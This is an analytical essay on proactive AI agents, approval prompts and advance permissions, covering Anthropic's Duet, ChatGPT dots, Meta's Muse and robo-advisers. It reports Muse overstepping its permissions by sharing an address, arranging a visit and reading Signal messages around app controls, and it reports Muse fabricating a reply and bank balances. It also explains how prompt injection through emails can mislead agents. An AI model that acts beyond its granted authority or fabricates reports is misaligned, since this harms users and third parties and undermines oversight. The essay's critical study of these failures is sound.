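Duet has filled in the county's health permit form, one of the items on the checklist, but it needs the owner to approve the $640 fee. It shows the amount and what it is for, and the owner can approve the payment in Link, a payment service, or choose "Not now". The request has a time limit, with eight minutes left in the demonstration. A short limit prevents an old approval from triggering a payment after circumstances have changed, but it also requires the owner to be available and may force a hurried decision.

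Later the owner tells Duet to send the slides to an investor called Elena. Duet writes the email, adds a link to the company's documents, and asks "Send from you?" before sending it. The owner has to confirm something they just requested, but they get to see the wording and the link first. In the test by Pei and colleagues, Opus 5.5, the model behind Duet, added a name, a place and a request to a two-word message. A preview would let the user remove such additions, provided they read it.

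Duet seeks less approval when it handles the permit. After the payment goes through, it reports that it has asked the county for an inspection on 6 or 7 November, and the demonstration shows no separate approval for those dates. Duet contacts the county about something the owner hadn't mentioned, even though it checks before sending an email the owner asked for.

This makes sense if the rule depends on how much harm an action could do. An email to an investor can disclose confidential documents and can't be taken back, while the owner can probably change an inspection date. But the owner might be away on both days, or might regard all contact with officials as their own job. In the study by Oh and colleagues, people lost trust in an agent that added a harmless calendar entry without asking, but in that case the user had explicitly told it to ask. The café owner may be happy with the inspection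 request unless they have given a similar instruction.

Signing and deleting deserve at least as much care as paying. A company may be able to recover a mistaken $640 payment, but a signature can commit it to a contract for years, and deleting the only copy of a file is permanent. A request to approve a signature should therefore include the document and its main terms, and a request to approve a deletion should list what would be deleted.

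The demonstration shows what Anthropic wants Duet to do, but gives little evidence of how often it succeeds. The best available guide is how its model, Opus 5.5, performs elsewhere. In a test by Pei and colleagues, experts accepted about 70% of the model's responses to everyday situations. At that rate, users would have to reject or correct many of Duet's proposals at the approval step.

### A television that got cheaper

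A dot can make several decisions before it asks the user for a single approval. In OpenAI's television example, the set is on sale for $300 less than the user paid a few weeks ago, and the dot checks the store's price-match policy before it asks to claim a refund.

To notice the saving, the dot needs the current price and the receipt, which it might find in the user's email. It then has to check that both prices are for the same model, since televisions with nearly identical names can differ. The policy may cover only purchases within a certain number of days, or exclude special sales. All of this is preparation, so if the dot concludes that the user isn't eligible, it can drop the matter without having taken any of their attention.

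If the user does seem eligible, the dot could in principle file the claim straight away. Suppose that there is a 90% chance that the claim is valid and wanted, that a mistaken claim would waste $20 worth of the user's time, and that answering a question takes $1 worth. Filing without asking is then worth

0.9 × 300 − 0.1 × 20 = $268,

and asking first is worth 0.9 × 300 − 1 = $269. The two are almost equal, and above a probability of 95% the dot would do better not to ask.

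Expected value is therefore a weak reason for the approval step here. A better one is that the dot would be making a claim in the user's name, and the user hasn't authorised it to deal with the store. The ledger of permissions that Tang and colleagues propose would block the claim until the user agreed, however good the odds. The user may also know something the dot doesn't, for example that they have already returned the television.

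Filing the claim may require signing in to the store's website. Since 2 December, a dot has been able to do this with a login saved in ChatGPT's own password manager or in 1Password, after the user approves. OpenAI says the model never sees the password when the login comes from 1Password. Xcelcor's *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that the dot stays signed in after the task ends, until the session expires or the user clears the cookies.

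So one approved refund could leave a dot with access to an account that contains the user's address, past orders and perhaps a saved card. The dot still isn't supposed to buy anything without asking, but the store's login screen would no longer stop a mistaken purchase. Signing the dot out as soon as it has filed the claim would be safer. Xcelcor advises users to check which websites the dot may open, and which password manager is connected, before they approve a login.

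In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI extended to Plus users in the United States on the same day, the user adds a card, then reviews and approves each purchase, according to the help pages in OpenAI's *ChatGPT* collection. Ortiz describes the purchase as taking place inside ChatGPT, so ChatGPT can require approval at the moment of payment. If an agent pays at a store's own checkout with a card saved there, Wallet can't provide the same protection, and the user depends on the agent's general rules about sensitive actions.

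### When people tire of being asked

The refund might need two approvals, one to sign in and one to file the claim. A dot that looks after a household's bills, shopping and travel could easily produce dozens of approval requests a day. An approval protects the user only if they read the request. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that frequent approval prompts frustrate users of coding agents, who then switch to a mode without enforced limits.

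A user who approves every request without reading it has in effect given the agent unlimited standing authority, yet each approval is still recorded as agreement. Frequent requests are therefore worse than an inconvenience, because both the user and the company may believe that someone is checking.

A made-up example shows how much sorting requests by risk could help. Suppose an agent could take 40 actions a day. Four are serious, each with a loss of 300 if unwanted, and 36 are minor, each with a loss of 2. The user wouldn't want 5% of each kind. Each day the user reads ten requests carefully, without knowing which ones matter, and approves the other 30 unread.

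| What the agent asks about | Requests per day | Average daily loss from unwanted actions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 40 | 47.7 |
| Serious actions only | 4 | 3.6 |
| Serious actions only, but it mistakes one in ten of them for minor | 3.6 | 9.6 |

When the agent asks about everything, three quarters of the unwanted serious actions go ahead. If it asks only about the four serious actions, the user reads every request, and the agent makes a few more minor mistakes, which hardly matter. Sorting serious actions from minor ones helps even if the agent is bad at it. In this example, the agent would have to misjudge nearly three quarters of the serious actions before asking about everything worked better.

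Asking about everything would still be a poor policy if users were more diligent. If each question is a loss of 1, as in the calendar example, someone who read all 40 would lose 40 a day to questions alone, compared with a total of 7.6 for someone who read four and accepted the occasional minor mistake.

An agent can also combine similar actions into one request. In Anthropic's demonstration, the 27 refunds appear as a single item in the briefing, along with the fact that 19 of the wrong orders came from one location. The owner would probably miss that pattern if the refunds arrived one at a time. But a refund to the wrong customer, or for ten times the right amount, is easier to overlook in a list of 27, so the agent could list unusual amounts separately.

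A request that says only "Approve refund request?" gives the user nothing to check. A useful request would name the store, the television and the expected $300, and state which personal details the dot will send. Even then, people tend to accept what a computer has prepared. Many of the radiologists who received wrong ratings of mammograms followed them, even though they were examining the images themselves.

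### Instructions from strangers

An agent that searches its user's email for signs of what they need reads a lot of text written by other people. Some of those people may write instructions for the agent, perhaps in a part of a message or web page that a person wouldn't notice. This is called prompt injection. It can work because a language model receives both its user's instructions and the material it is reading as text, and can't always tell them apart.

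Anticipatory agents are more exposed to malicious instructions in messages than reactive ones. If a user asks for a summary of an email and the email contains an instruction to change a password, the agent can compare that instruction with the request and see that it doesn't belong. An agent acting unasked has no request to use for comparison. It has to find things that need doing, and most of the evidence for them is in messages from other people. "Please send the signed form by Friday" may be a real task it should notice, or it may come from a fraudster.

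An attacker can mislead an agent without hiding anything. In the study of General User Models, the system treated a phishing email as evidence of its user's interests. On VibeLifeBench, no model refused a fraudulent request for a fee to speed up a visa. In both cases the agent was wrong about what the person needed, so telling it to ignore commands in emails would not have been enough.

Approval offers limited protection here because the agent may pass on the deception. Suppose a fake email offers the television's owner a $300 refund and links to a copy of the store's website. A dot that treats the email as real would ask the user to approve a login to collect the refund. The user might distrust the email but accept the same story from their own assistant. To catch the fraud, they would have to notice that the web address is wrong, and Xcelcor describes checking the address as part of approving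 a login.

OpenAI describes several safeguards, each of which covers part of the problem. The model doesn't see the user's password, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal the password, though one might still cause it to misuse an account that is already open. Only the user can text their dot, so strangers can't send it instructions by text, but they can still email the user, and the dot may read the email.

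OpenAI lists four safeguards for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product, including confirmations before high-impact actions, monitoring for prompt injection, refusal of certain tasks, and a "watch mode" that requires the user to supervise the agent on some websites. Watch mode is of little use for an agent that works while its user sleeps. OpenAI acknowledges that neither these measures nor the protections for dots remove all the risk.

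The separate check before a dot acts could be the most valuable of these safeguards, depending on what it examines. If the checker reads the same false email and considers only whether a refund claim seems reasonable, it may make the same mistake as the dot. It would do better to check facts the sender can't control, such as whether the web address matches the one on the original receipt. Read-only research also limits the damage, since a deceived agent can't make a payment while it can only read. But its searches can still reveal private information, and false information it picks up overnight may affect what it proposes in the morning.

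### How much of this is anticipation?

OpenAI's examples of what dots do vary in how much the dot decides. The television and a sudden rise in the user's internet bill are clear cases of anticipation, because the user hasn't asked anyone to look for either problem. Watching for apartments that match a budget and a list of preferences is closer to carrying out a long-running request. Building a website for a small business also carries out a request, though a dot that later looks for customers unprompted would go beyond it.

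Duet's demonstration also mixes requested and unrequested work. The owner asks for the email to Elena, but Duet decides by itself that the Chicago opening needs a checklist. Choosing such a task meets even Tang and colleagues' stricter definition of proactivity, although Duet then waits for permission to pay the permit fee.

Both products therefore take a lot of initiative in finding and preparing work but much less in finishing it, which is sensible for agents whose guesses are often wrong.

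Requiring approval works badly when the need is urgent. After the late-night flight cancellation, a dot could find the last two seats and text the sleeping passenger, but it couldn't buy one without approval. The passenger could authorise such purchases in advance, but then nobody would check how the agent interpreted that permission until it had spent the money.

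## Meta Muse and the keyboard sale: when an agent stretches its permission

In September 2026, Meta's agent Muse, acting on advance permission of this kind, sent a stranger to a man's home. Meta, which owns Facebook, had launched Muse on 8 September. It called Muse an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals" (Kantra, *Meta wants you to trust Muse, its new AI agent*, 2026) and said it could negotiate, fill in forms and pay for things without constant supervision. Like a dot, Muse has its own computer in the company's cloud. The marketing news site PPC Land reported at launch that Muse stops to ask before it sends an email or spends money, but selling something through Facebook's own messages involves neither.

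### A pickup the seller didn't know about

Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto who reviews consumer technology, wanted to sell a keyboard on Facebook Marketplace. As an experiment, he let Muse handle his listings for a day. He entered his address as the pickup location and approved automatic replies, according to *Meta's Muse sent a Facebook Marketplace buyer to a seller's home* (Arntz, 2026), which draws on reporting by Business Insider. Muse bargained with a buyer, agreed to a low price, gave him Robb's address and arranged for him to come.

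Late that night, Muse told Robb what had happened. Robb posted a screenshot of its message, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Meta’s Muse shared a user’s address with a Marketplace buyer, he says*. The buyer had reached the building at about 9:15 pm and sent several messages. At 9:27 Robb's account automatically replied "Yep I'm here!", although Robb wasn't available. Nobody came down, and at 9:38 the buyer left and gave Robb a negative rating. Muse wrote that the false reply "is on me". It had already apologised to the buyer in Robb's name and proposed meeting on a different day. Robb then ordered it to check with him before agreeing to any pickup.

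The times may not be exact, because they come from Muse's own report, and Muse had just told the buyer something false. The visit itself is not in doubt, because Robb and the buyer later made amends.

Whether Muse had permission was harder to settle. David Singleton, who leads engineering for Meta's consumer AI products, wrote on X that he had contacted Robb to investigate. He added that in similar cases Meta had consistently found Muse was following direct instructions and had correctly asked for permission. Robb replied that Muse hadn't asked him about the sale until the buyer had already arrived. As Sood pointed out in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (2026), Singleton's statement described other cases and didn't establish what had happened in this one. Singleton also wrote it less than three weeks after Muse's public launch, so he can't have had many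 such cases to draw from.

The explanation came out in October, after Meta discussed the incident with Robb. He learned that Muse had disclosed his address because of "always allow" permissions he had granted when he first let it use his Marketplace profile, as Grantham-Philips reports in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share* (2026). The pickup address was stored in that profile. Robb said he had expected Muse to check with him before sharing the address or accepting an offer, whatever the settings.

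The public heard this explanation from Robb, but it fits most of what both sides had said. Muse had a permission but never asked about this buyer. Singleton's claim that Muse "correctly asked for permission" would be true here only if a question during setup counts as asking about a visit that nobody had yet proposed.

### One permission, several acts

Muse checks each action against permissions the user has already given. According to the technology news site SiliconANGLE, a component called Sentinel, which the agent can't override, stands between Muse and the outside world. An action goes ahead if an existing policy authorises it; otherwise, Muse asks the user.

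This is a sensible design, and close to the ledger of permissions that Tang and colleagues propose. But how well it protects users depends on how finely it distinguishes actions. A Marketplace message can answer a question about a keyboard, but it can also accept an offer, reveal where somebody lives or make a promise. If a single permission covers "send Marketplace messages", all of these pass the same check. Meta hasn't published the policy that applied to Robb's sale, but a check this broad would explain why a component built to request missing permission didn't do so.

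The sale looks different when each step is taken separately.

| What Muse did | What Robb had authorised | What Muse could reasonably infer |
|---|---|---|
| Answered messages about the keyboard | Automatic replies | Nothing further needed |
| Accepted a low price | Handling the listing, though he expected to be asked about offers | Perhaps a small discount |
| Gave out the address | Covered by "always allow", though he expected to be asked | Permission to tell a buyer he had agreed to meet |
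| Arranged the visit | No specific permission reported | Very little, since it depended on when he would be home |
| Told the buyer he was there | Nothing | Nothing |

Robb had the most reason to expect Muse to use some discretion over the price. Someone who hands over the bargaining usually wants the agent to bargain, and if Robb set no minimum for the keyboard, Muse had to guess how low he would go. What happened with another item is harder to excuse, because Robb had set a minimum price and Muse seems to have suggested that he would accept $100 less. Meta acknowledged this error when the Associated Press asked about it, but didn't comment further.

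The message saying that Robb was at home is the clearest failure, because Muse made it up, and no permission to reply for him could have made that acceptable. Without evidence that Robb was there, such as a message from him, Muse should have asked him or told the buyer it didn't know. The buyer waited another 11 minutes after the false reply.

Each step probably seemed reasonable given the one before. Muse had a buyer, so it agreed a price, and once it had a price, the buyer needed an address. But if Muse could be 90% sure at each of four steps that Robb would approve, and the doubts were independent, the chance that he would approve of all four would be only 66%. An agent that infers authority for each step from the last can therefore end up far from anything the user agreed to, even if each inference is likely to be right.

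Meta's best defence is that Robb entered the pickup address so that buyers would know where to go, and he chose "always allow". An agent that sought approval for every message would have been no use to him. He accepts part of this, since he warned that other people could misunderstand how much access they were granting. The defence is reasonable for the address, but it doesn't cover the visit, because Muse had no information about whether anybody would be at home.

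### Why having an address doesn't mean being allowed to share it

Under contextual integrity, the theory of privacy that General User Models use in their audit step, a disclosure is appropriate if it fits the setting the information came from. Sellers normally give their address to a buyer after agreeing on a time to meet, not to everyone who makes an offer. Robb's address went to the right kind of person, but before Robb had decided to meet him.

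An agent may also need information that it should never share. Muse could have used the address to suggest a public meeting place nearby, or to check whether a buyer lived too far away, without revealing it to anyone. Permissions to store a fact, use it and share it with a particular person are separate, and "always allow" gave Robb no obvious way to grant one without the others.

Disclosure is also irreversible, unlike the price. Robb could have refused to sell at the low price and left the buyer annoyed, but he couldn't make the buyer forget where he lived. Robb, who lives in a building with security, told the Associated Press that it could have been far worse if a stranger had turned up at the home of "someone more vulnerable".

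The harness could catch much of this without subtle judgement. It already has the user's address, so it can hold any outgoing message that contains it until the user approves. It can likewise check any price against the user's minimum. Commitments to a time are harder to detect because people phrase them in many ways, but a language model could flag most of them. Robb could have answered a request like "Give your address to this buyer, who wants to come at 9:15 tonight?" in a few seconds.

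### Instructions that didn't hold

Seven months earlier, OpenClaw had deleted Summer Yue's emails after a summary left out her instruction to wait. In both cases, an agent did something its user expected to be asked about, but the limits failed for different reasons.

Yue had stated her limit, and the agent lost it. As far as is known, Robb had only assumed that Muse would check with him, so it had no such instruction to remember. A better memory might have saved Yue's emails, but it wouldn't have made Muse check with Robb. Muse also disregarded the minimum price Robb had set, which is closer to Yue's case. Meta hasn't explained that error, so there is no basis for blaming a faulty summary for it too.

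In both cases the software gave the agent the power to act but didn't enforce the limit on that power, which existed only as a sentence in a chat or a belief the user held. Robb's later order never to agree to a pickup without checking has the same weakness if Muse only remembers it. The order becomes dependable only if Muse turns it into a policy that Sentinel enforces, which would block an unapproved pickup even if the model forgot or misread the order.

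### The messages Meta's employees received

On 18 November, Reuters published the investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted actions by Muse. Many came from a group where staff report problems to the team building the agent.

Muse was giving one employee information about tides and fishing weather when it included the balances of two bank accounts, to the cent. He had never discussed banking with it and feared that the balances belonged to somebody else. Other employees received messages about a childcare request they hadn't made and orders they hadn't placed. Muse offered to help one of them contact the seller of a coffee table, in what the employee called "not my conversation". *‘An extreme privacy violation’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another employee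 said Muse had booked a non-refundable Airbnb stay without permission. If that account is accurate, Muse broke Meta's promise at launch that it would ask before spending money.

A member of Meta's Superintelligence team told the feedback group that the messages appeared to be hallucinations, statements that a language model makes up and presents as fact. Muse has built-in prompts meant to engage users between sessions, and the model seemed to be making things up in response. These fabrications tended to be about uncomfortable subjects such as money and security.

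This explanation matters for how an anticipatory agent should start work. Tang and colleagues require that such an agent be able to stay silent and that it aim at a benefit the user would endorse. A prompt designed to bring the user back has a different purpose. If it pushes the model to write a message on a day when nothing has happened, the model has to find a subject, and it may invent something that will get the user's attention, such as a bank balance.

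Reuters couldn't establish whether Muse had made up the balances or revealed other people's. Ma (2026), in *Surprising messages from the Muse AI agent are unnerving Meta's own employees*, writes that the out-of-context messages were confirmed as hallucinations, but doesn't say who confirmed this. Meta runs each user's agent on a separate virtual machine, which makes a mix-up between accounts less likely. A recipient can't tell an invented balance, which is an annoyance, from a real one, which is a serious breach of somebody's privacy.

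One employee's complaint had a firmer basis. Muse had reminded her to answer a message from her sister on Signal, an encrypted messaging service, although she had never connected Muse to Signal. A colleague found that Muse had default permission to read notifications on Android phones. Encryption protects a message between two phones, but the receiving phone displays the text in a notification, where any app with that permission can read it.

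Reuters worked with staff from Signal and the AI Now Institute, a non-profit that studies AI's effects on society, to test this. When the testers asked Muse to read Signal messages, it read them from notifications on an Android phone. On an Apple laptop, it used screenshots and the accessibility tools that help people with disabilities operate a computer. Both methods bypassed the "Connector" tool, where users choose which apps to link. The same requests failed on an iPhone.

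This is the same problem as in the keyboard sale, with a different permission. A user lets an agent see notifications, perhaps so that it can mention a delivery, and the agent treats this as access to everything that appears in them. Meta spokesperson Daniel Roberts told Reuters that Muse can reach other apps only through permissions that users explicitly grant. That may accurately describe the settings, but it doesn't address the employee's complaint that she hadn't understood she was granting access to her sister's messages.

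Roberts called the examples "isolated incidents" and said Meta had already dealt with many of the invented messages. Meta also told Ma that employees test versions of Muse that differ from the public one, and that the testing is meant to find such problems.

### How common is this?

These cases can't show how often Muse goes wrong. It had more than ten million downloads by November, but one person can install it on several devices and never use it. Meta has disclosed that about a quarter of the people who set up an account return each day. Nobody outside the company knows how many sales Muse has handled, or in how many of them it gave out an address.

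Suppose four million people use it regularly. If one in 100,000 of them had an experience like Robb's each month, there would be 40 cases, and if one in 1,000 did, there would be 4,000. One famous case and two dozen posts could fit either rate, because most people who have a bad experience don't post about it and few posts attract a reporter. The employees' posts are an especially poor guide to the public's experience because they come from people testing unfinished versions, in a group set up to collect complaints. Some may also be mistaken, as Singleton believes earlier reports were.

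The claim of "isolated incidents" is equally hard to support from outside. Meta could support it by asking the sellers in a random sample of completed sales whether they had approved each disclosure and appointment. If all 3,000 sellers in a sample said they had, Meta could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 sales involved an unapproved disclosure or appointment.

The Signal tests are stronger evidence than the posts because the testers could produce the behaviour on request. The tests show that Muse could read the messages on devices set up the same way, but not how often it does this unprompted. Reuters concluded that the problem was continuing and might affect other people.

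### The buyer's side

The buyer drove half an hour to collect the keyboard and left angry without it, according to Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Meta's Muse AI surprises users*. Every message he received came from Robb's account. He seems to have believed that Robb was writing them, since he waited for someone to come down and gave Robb a bad rating when nobody did.

Horvitz's rule weighs gains and losses only to the user, so it leaves out the buyer's. Robb lost little more than a good rating and some peace of mind. If the drive home took as long as the drive there, the buyer lost 83 minutes, including the wait. If asking Robb whether he would be at home would have taken a minute of his time, and the buyer's minutes count the same as Robb's, Muse should have asked unless it was at least 98.8% sure that someone would be there to hand over the keyboard. An agent that counts only its own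 user's time will send other people on wasted journeys whenever asking would inconvenience that user.

People who never chose to use an agent can also lose privacy. The security researcher Veronica Rivera told Grantham-Philips that when an agent reads somebody's inbox, it reads what friends and relatives wrote. The employee's sister had picked an encrypted service, but Meta's software still read her message. She had no setting to change, because the permission was on someone else's phone.

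Large companies can refuse to deal with agents. Amazon doesn't let Muse shop on its site, and the head of JPMorgan Chase has said the bank won't let agents into customers' accounts. A private buyer can refuse only if he knows he is dealing with an agent.

That is the main argument for disclosure. If the messages had carried a label such as "Sent by Matt's AI agent", the buyer could have asked, before driving over, whether Matt himself had confirmed the time. He would also have had reason to doubt the message "Yep I'm here!" after 12 minutes on the pavement. Meta owns both Muse and Marketplace, so it could add the label automatically rather than leave it to the agent or its user.

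Disclosure has drawbacks for the seller. Some buyers would avoid a listing that software manages. Others might try to exploit the software, for instance by claiming that the owner had already agreed to a lower price or by writing hidden instructions for it to follow (prompt injection). People may also stop noticing labels that appear on every message. And Muse would have given out Robb's address even if its messages had been labeled.

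These drawbacks are good reasons to protect the agent better, but they don't justify letting someone travel to a stranger's home because of messages from a program he thinks is a person. A label matters most when the other person is about to spend money, travel or reveal something because of what the agent wrote. In those cases, the label should come with a confirmation from the user. The buyer in this sale needed to know that someone would be there, and only Robb could tell him.

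The changes that followed have mostly addressed other problems. Meta says it has fixed many of the hallucinated messages, and it plans a version of Muse whose virtual machines Meta itself could not access. A columnist for Inc. magazine reported that Muse had read his private messages. Meta spokesperson Andy Stone said such access was entirely optional, but the columnist said he hadn't granted it. After the report, Apple announced new controls for Mac computers in October and changed its operating system in November. None of these changes would have stopped Muse from inviting a buyer to an empty apartment. Meta's terms of service still hold users responsible for what the agent does.

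Robb has disconnected Muse from most of his apps. He expects such agents to improve, has been testing a rival, and said he would consider turning Muse back on.

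## Portfolio rebalancing: acting under authority given in advance

Matt Robb's "always allow" covered more than he meant it to. Investment firms also act on permission given in advance, and many of their clients see a trade only after it has happened. But a written agreement sets out what the firm may do, and American law requires the firm to act in the client's interest.

### How automatic rebalancing works

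A robo-adviser is an investment firm that manages clients' money mainly through software. A new client fills in a questionnaire about things like age, income and goals, and the software proposes a mix of investments. Once the client accepts, the software rebalances the account, which means keeping it close to that mix.

Suppose a client invests $100,000 with a target of 60% stocks and 40% bonds. Under the agreement, the software trades only when the share of stocks leaves a drift band of five percentage points on either side of the target. Stocks then rise 25% while bonds stay flat, so the stocks are worth $75,000 and the account $115,000. Stocks now make up 65.2% of the account, which is outside the band. To return to 60%, or $69,000, the software sells $6,000 of stocks and buys bonds with the money.

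The client originally paid $4,800 for the stocks that the software sold, so the sale produces a taxable gain of $1,200. At a tax rate of 15%, the client owes $180. Adding new money can sometimes avoid this tax. If the client had happened to add $10,000 and the software had put it all into bonds, stocks would have been back at 60% without a sale.

The width of the band determines how often the software trades. With a five-point band and flat bonds, it doesn't trade until stocks have risen 23.8% or fallen 18.5%. With a one-point band, a rise of 4.3% would trigger a trade, and the client would have many more small sales to pay tax on.

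Rebalancing mainly controls risk. If stocks fall 20% after the sale, the client loses $1,200 less than they would have without it, but they also gain $1,200 less if stocks rise 20%.

A rebalancing program isn't an anticipatory agent under Tang and colleagues' stricter definition, because the client decided in advance what it would do and when. But it works at the greatest intervention depth, since it spends the client's money without further confirmation. Because it doesn't have to guess what the client needs, it is a good case for studying authority separately from prediction.

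### A house that the rule doesn't cover

Suppose the client needs $30,000 for a house in three months and hasn't told the adviser. Software that follows the agreement still sells $6,000 of stocks. An agent that can read the client's email might find a message from a mortgage lender and conclude that the client will soon need cash. To set aside $30,000 and keep the other $85,000 at 60/40, it would have to sell $24,000 of stocks and $6,000 of bonds.

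| | Software that follows the agreement | Agent that acts on the email |
|---|---|---|
| Stocks sold | $6,000 | $24,000 |
| Taxable gain | $1,200 | $4,800 |
| Tax at 15% | $180 | $720 |
| Reason for the trade | Stocks passed 65% of the account | Stocks passed 65%, and the client seems to be buying a house |
| What the client agreed to | This trade, by formula | Only the first $6,000 |

The agent may well be right. Money needed in three months is usually safer outside the stock market, and if stocks fell 30%, selling the extra $18,000 would save the client $5,400. But the email would also fit a client who is refinancing a home they already own, comparing lenders for a purchase next year, or planning to pay from savings at another bank. In any of those cases, the agent has made the client pay $540 of tax early and sold investments they wanted to keep.

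Even if the agent is right about the house, it has also guessed where the money should come from. After the agreed sale, the account holds $46,000 of bonds, which would cover the $30,000 without selling more stocks. The rest of the account would then be 81% stocks, well above the 60% the client chose, but the client might accept that for a few months to put off the tax.

The agent has no good reason to decide this alone, because there are three months left and the client can answer a question this week. It should make the agreed sale and ask about the rest.

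If stocks had fallen 25% instead, the agent should hold off trading until the client replies. Stocks would then make up 52.9% of an $85,000 account, and the rule would require the agent to buy $6,000 more, leaving only $34,000 in bonds shortly before the client needs $30,000. A lender's email can therefore justify pausing a trade that the client authorised, but not making a larger trade without the client's authorisation.

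### The legal basis in the United States

An investment adviser with discretionary authority can trade in a client's account without asking about each trade. The client normally grants this authority in the contract with the adviser. Under the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, the adviser is also a fiduciary, which means it must act in the client's best interest. It must take care that its advice suits the client, and it must not put its own interests first or hide conflicts of interest. The adviser is responsible for making decisions properly, even though the client has authorized it to make them.

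The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American markets and advisers, confirmed in staff guidance (SEC, 2017) that robo-advisers have the same fiduciary obligations as other registered advisers. The full text appears in *Investment Adviser Perspectives* (Morgan Lewis, 2017), a law firm's collection of documents on digital advice.

The guidance offers suggestions, and firms may meet their obligations in other ways. It recommends telling clients that an algorithm manages their account, what its limits are, and when the firm might override it. For example, firms should tell clients that the software may rebalance more often than they expect or without regard to market conditions. Firms should also consider testing their code before and after they put it into use, and telling clients about code changes that could materially affect their portfolios.

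The staff suggested that firms explain how and when clients should update their information, and that firms not imply they consider anything beyond the questionnaire if they don't. A robo-adviser that never reads email can follow this advice, as long as the client understands that it won't account for a house unless they report it. A firm that advertises how much its agent takes into account would have a harder time relying on telling clients to report changes themselves.

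### Schwab's cash

A firm with discretionary authority can choose a rule that benefits the firm. Three subsidiaries of Charles Schwab paid $187 million in 2022 to settle charges over Schwab Intelligent Portfolios, a robo-adviser advertised as having no advisory or hidden fees.

The software kept part of each portfolio in cash. From March 2015 to November 2018, Schwab told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much. According to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022), Schwab's own data showed that under most market conditions, holding the cash would cause clients to make less money at the same level of risk. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid to clients. The SEC's head of enforcement said the amount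 of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make".

Such a loss is hard for a client to see. Suppose a $100,000 account holds 10% in cash that earns three percentage points less than the investments it replaces. The client is $300 a year worse off, but the statement shows no fee.

Schwab's subsidiaries neither admitted nor denied the findings. Of the $187 million, about $52 million was profit they had to give up, with interest, and $135 million was a penalty. The money was to go to harmed clients. Schwab also had to hire an independent consultant to review its policies on disclosure and marketing.

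Charles Schwab's *Schwab Statement on Settlement With SEC* explains that clients who enrol in the service consent to having their spare cash moved to accounts at Schwab's bank. But the clients had not been told that the cash would probably reduce their returns. This is a problem for any system that relies on a record of permissions, like the ledger that Tang and colleagues propose. Each transfer would have passed a check against the ledger, because the conflict of interest was in the rule that the clients had agreed to.

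### Betterment's missing trades

Betterment, another robo-adviser, got into trouble over trades it didn't make. Its software offered tax-loss harvesting, which reduces a client's taxes by selling investments that have lost value. Suppose a client bought a fund for $10,000 and it is now worth $8,000. The software sells it and immediately buys a similar fund, so the client stays invested but can set the $2,000 loss against gains on other investments. At a 15% tax rate, that saves $300 now, though the client may owe more tax when they sell the replacement.

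Clients had to turn the service on, and the software was then supposed to scan their accounts for losses. The SEC's *In the Matter of Betterment LLC* (2023) describes three things that went wrong between 2015 and 2019. The averages in the last column are calculated from the SEC's approximate figures.

| What went wrong | Who lost money | Tax benefits lost | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Betterment scanned accounts every other trading day but still advertised daily scans | About 25,000 clients | $1.9 million | $76 |
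| Betterment limited harvesting for clients who combined its portfolio with another manager's, and didn't tell them | At least 3,200 accounts | $1.0 million | $310 |
| Two coding errors switched the service off for clients who had switched it on | At least 700 accounts | $1.1 million | $1,570 |

The limits on combined portfolios made sense because American tax rules disallow a loss if the investor buys substantially the same investment within 30 days of the sale, and one portfolio might have bought what the other had just sold. The SEC objected that Betterment had not disclosed the limits.

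Both coding errors lasted more than two years, and Betterment learned of them only through questions from a client and an outside adviser. Clients had little chance of noticing. Betterment emailed them when the software made a trade, with the message that it "works hard for you automatically, every day", so a client who got no email could assume there had been nothing to harvest. Betterment could have exposed both errors at once by comparing, each day, the number of accounts with the service switched on and the number the software had scanned.

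Betterment's repairs were also incomplete. It told clients that one error might have affected them in 2018, although it had determined that the error had lasted nearly three years. It told nobody else about the other error because it wrongly concluded that the error had done no harm. In July 2018, the month after it learned of that error, Betterment added a clause to its contract that disclaimed liability for failing to harvest a loss. It didn't notify existing clients, who were supposed to check the website from time to time for changes to the contract. The SEC didn't find that the clause was a response to the error.

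When investigators asked which clients had switched the service on, Betterment couldn't produce accurate records covering a period of about a year and a half. Without such records, a firm can't show whether it acted within the permission its clients gave.

Betterment agreed to pay a $9 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings. The SEC (2023) said the money would go to affected clients, who had lost $4 million in tax benefits. In its first actions against robo-advisers, the SEC (2018) had already charged Wealthfront with making false statements about tax-loss harvesting.

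In the Schwab and Betterment cases, the regulator compared what the software did with what the firm had told clients it would do. This was possible because the software followed fixed rules. An agent based on a language model may handle the same situation differently from one day to the next, and its developer may not be able to describe its behaviour as exactly.

### General-purpose agents with brokerage accounts

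Brokerages began letting such agents trade in 2026. Public, an American brokerage, started rolling out its own agents on 31 March, according to Finder's *Is agentic trading safe?* (2026). Robinhood followed on 27 May with a service that lets customers connect another company's agent. Coinbase and SoFi launched products in June.

In late September, Robinhood started offering agents inside its own app to all of its roughly 29 million customers. Customers choose a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and give it instructions in plain English (Roberts, 2026, *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*). More than 150,000 had already opened accounts for agents under the earlier service, and agents were "transacting" on the platform nearly 30 million times a day. That is about 200 per account, so the figure may include requests for information as well as trades.

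A Robinhood executive told reporters that some customers use these agents for rebalancing (Bloomberg, *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards*, 2026). Other customers may give them more discretion. One of Robinhood's examples is an agent that checks the market each morning and trades if certain conditions hold, which is ordinary automation. Another looks for opportunities overnight, so it has to decide what counts as an opportunity.

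Robinhood's most dependable safeguard is a separate account. An agent can trade only with the money the customer puts there, so if the customer deposits $5,000 and the agent simply buys stocks, the customer can't lose more than $5,000. This limit works even if the agent misreads every instruction. But as with Muse and the notifications, it doesn't restrict what the agent can find out. According to Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview*, a connected agent can read the balances, positions and order history of all the customer's Robinhood accounts.

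Customers can also require an agent to get approval for each trade. Roberts describes this as an option, while Robinhood's *Put institutional power to work* says approvals are on by default in the app. The default matters because many people never change their settings.

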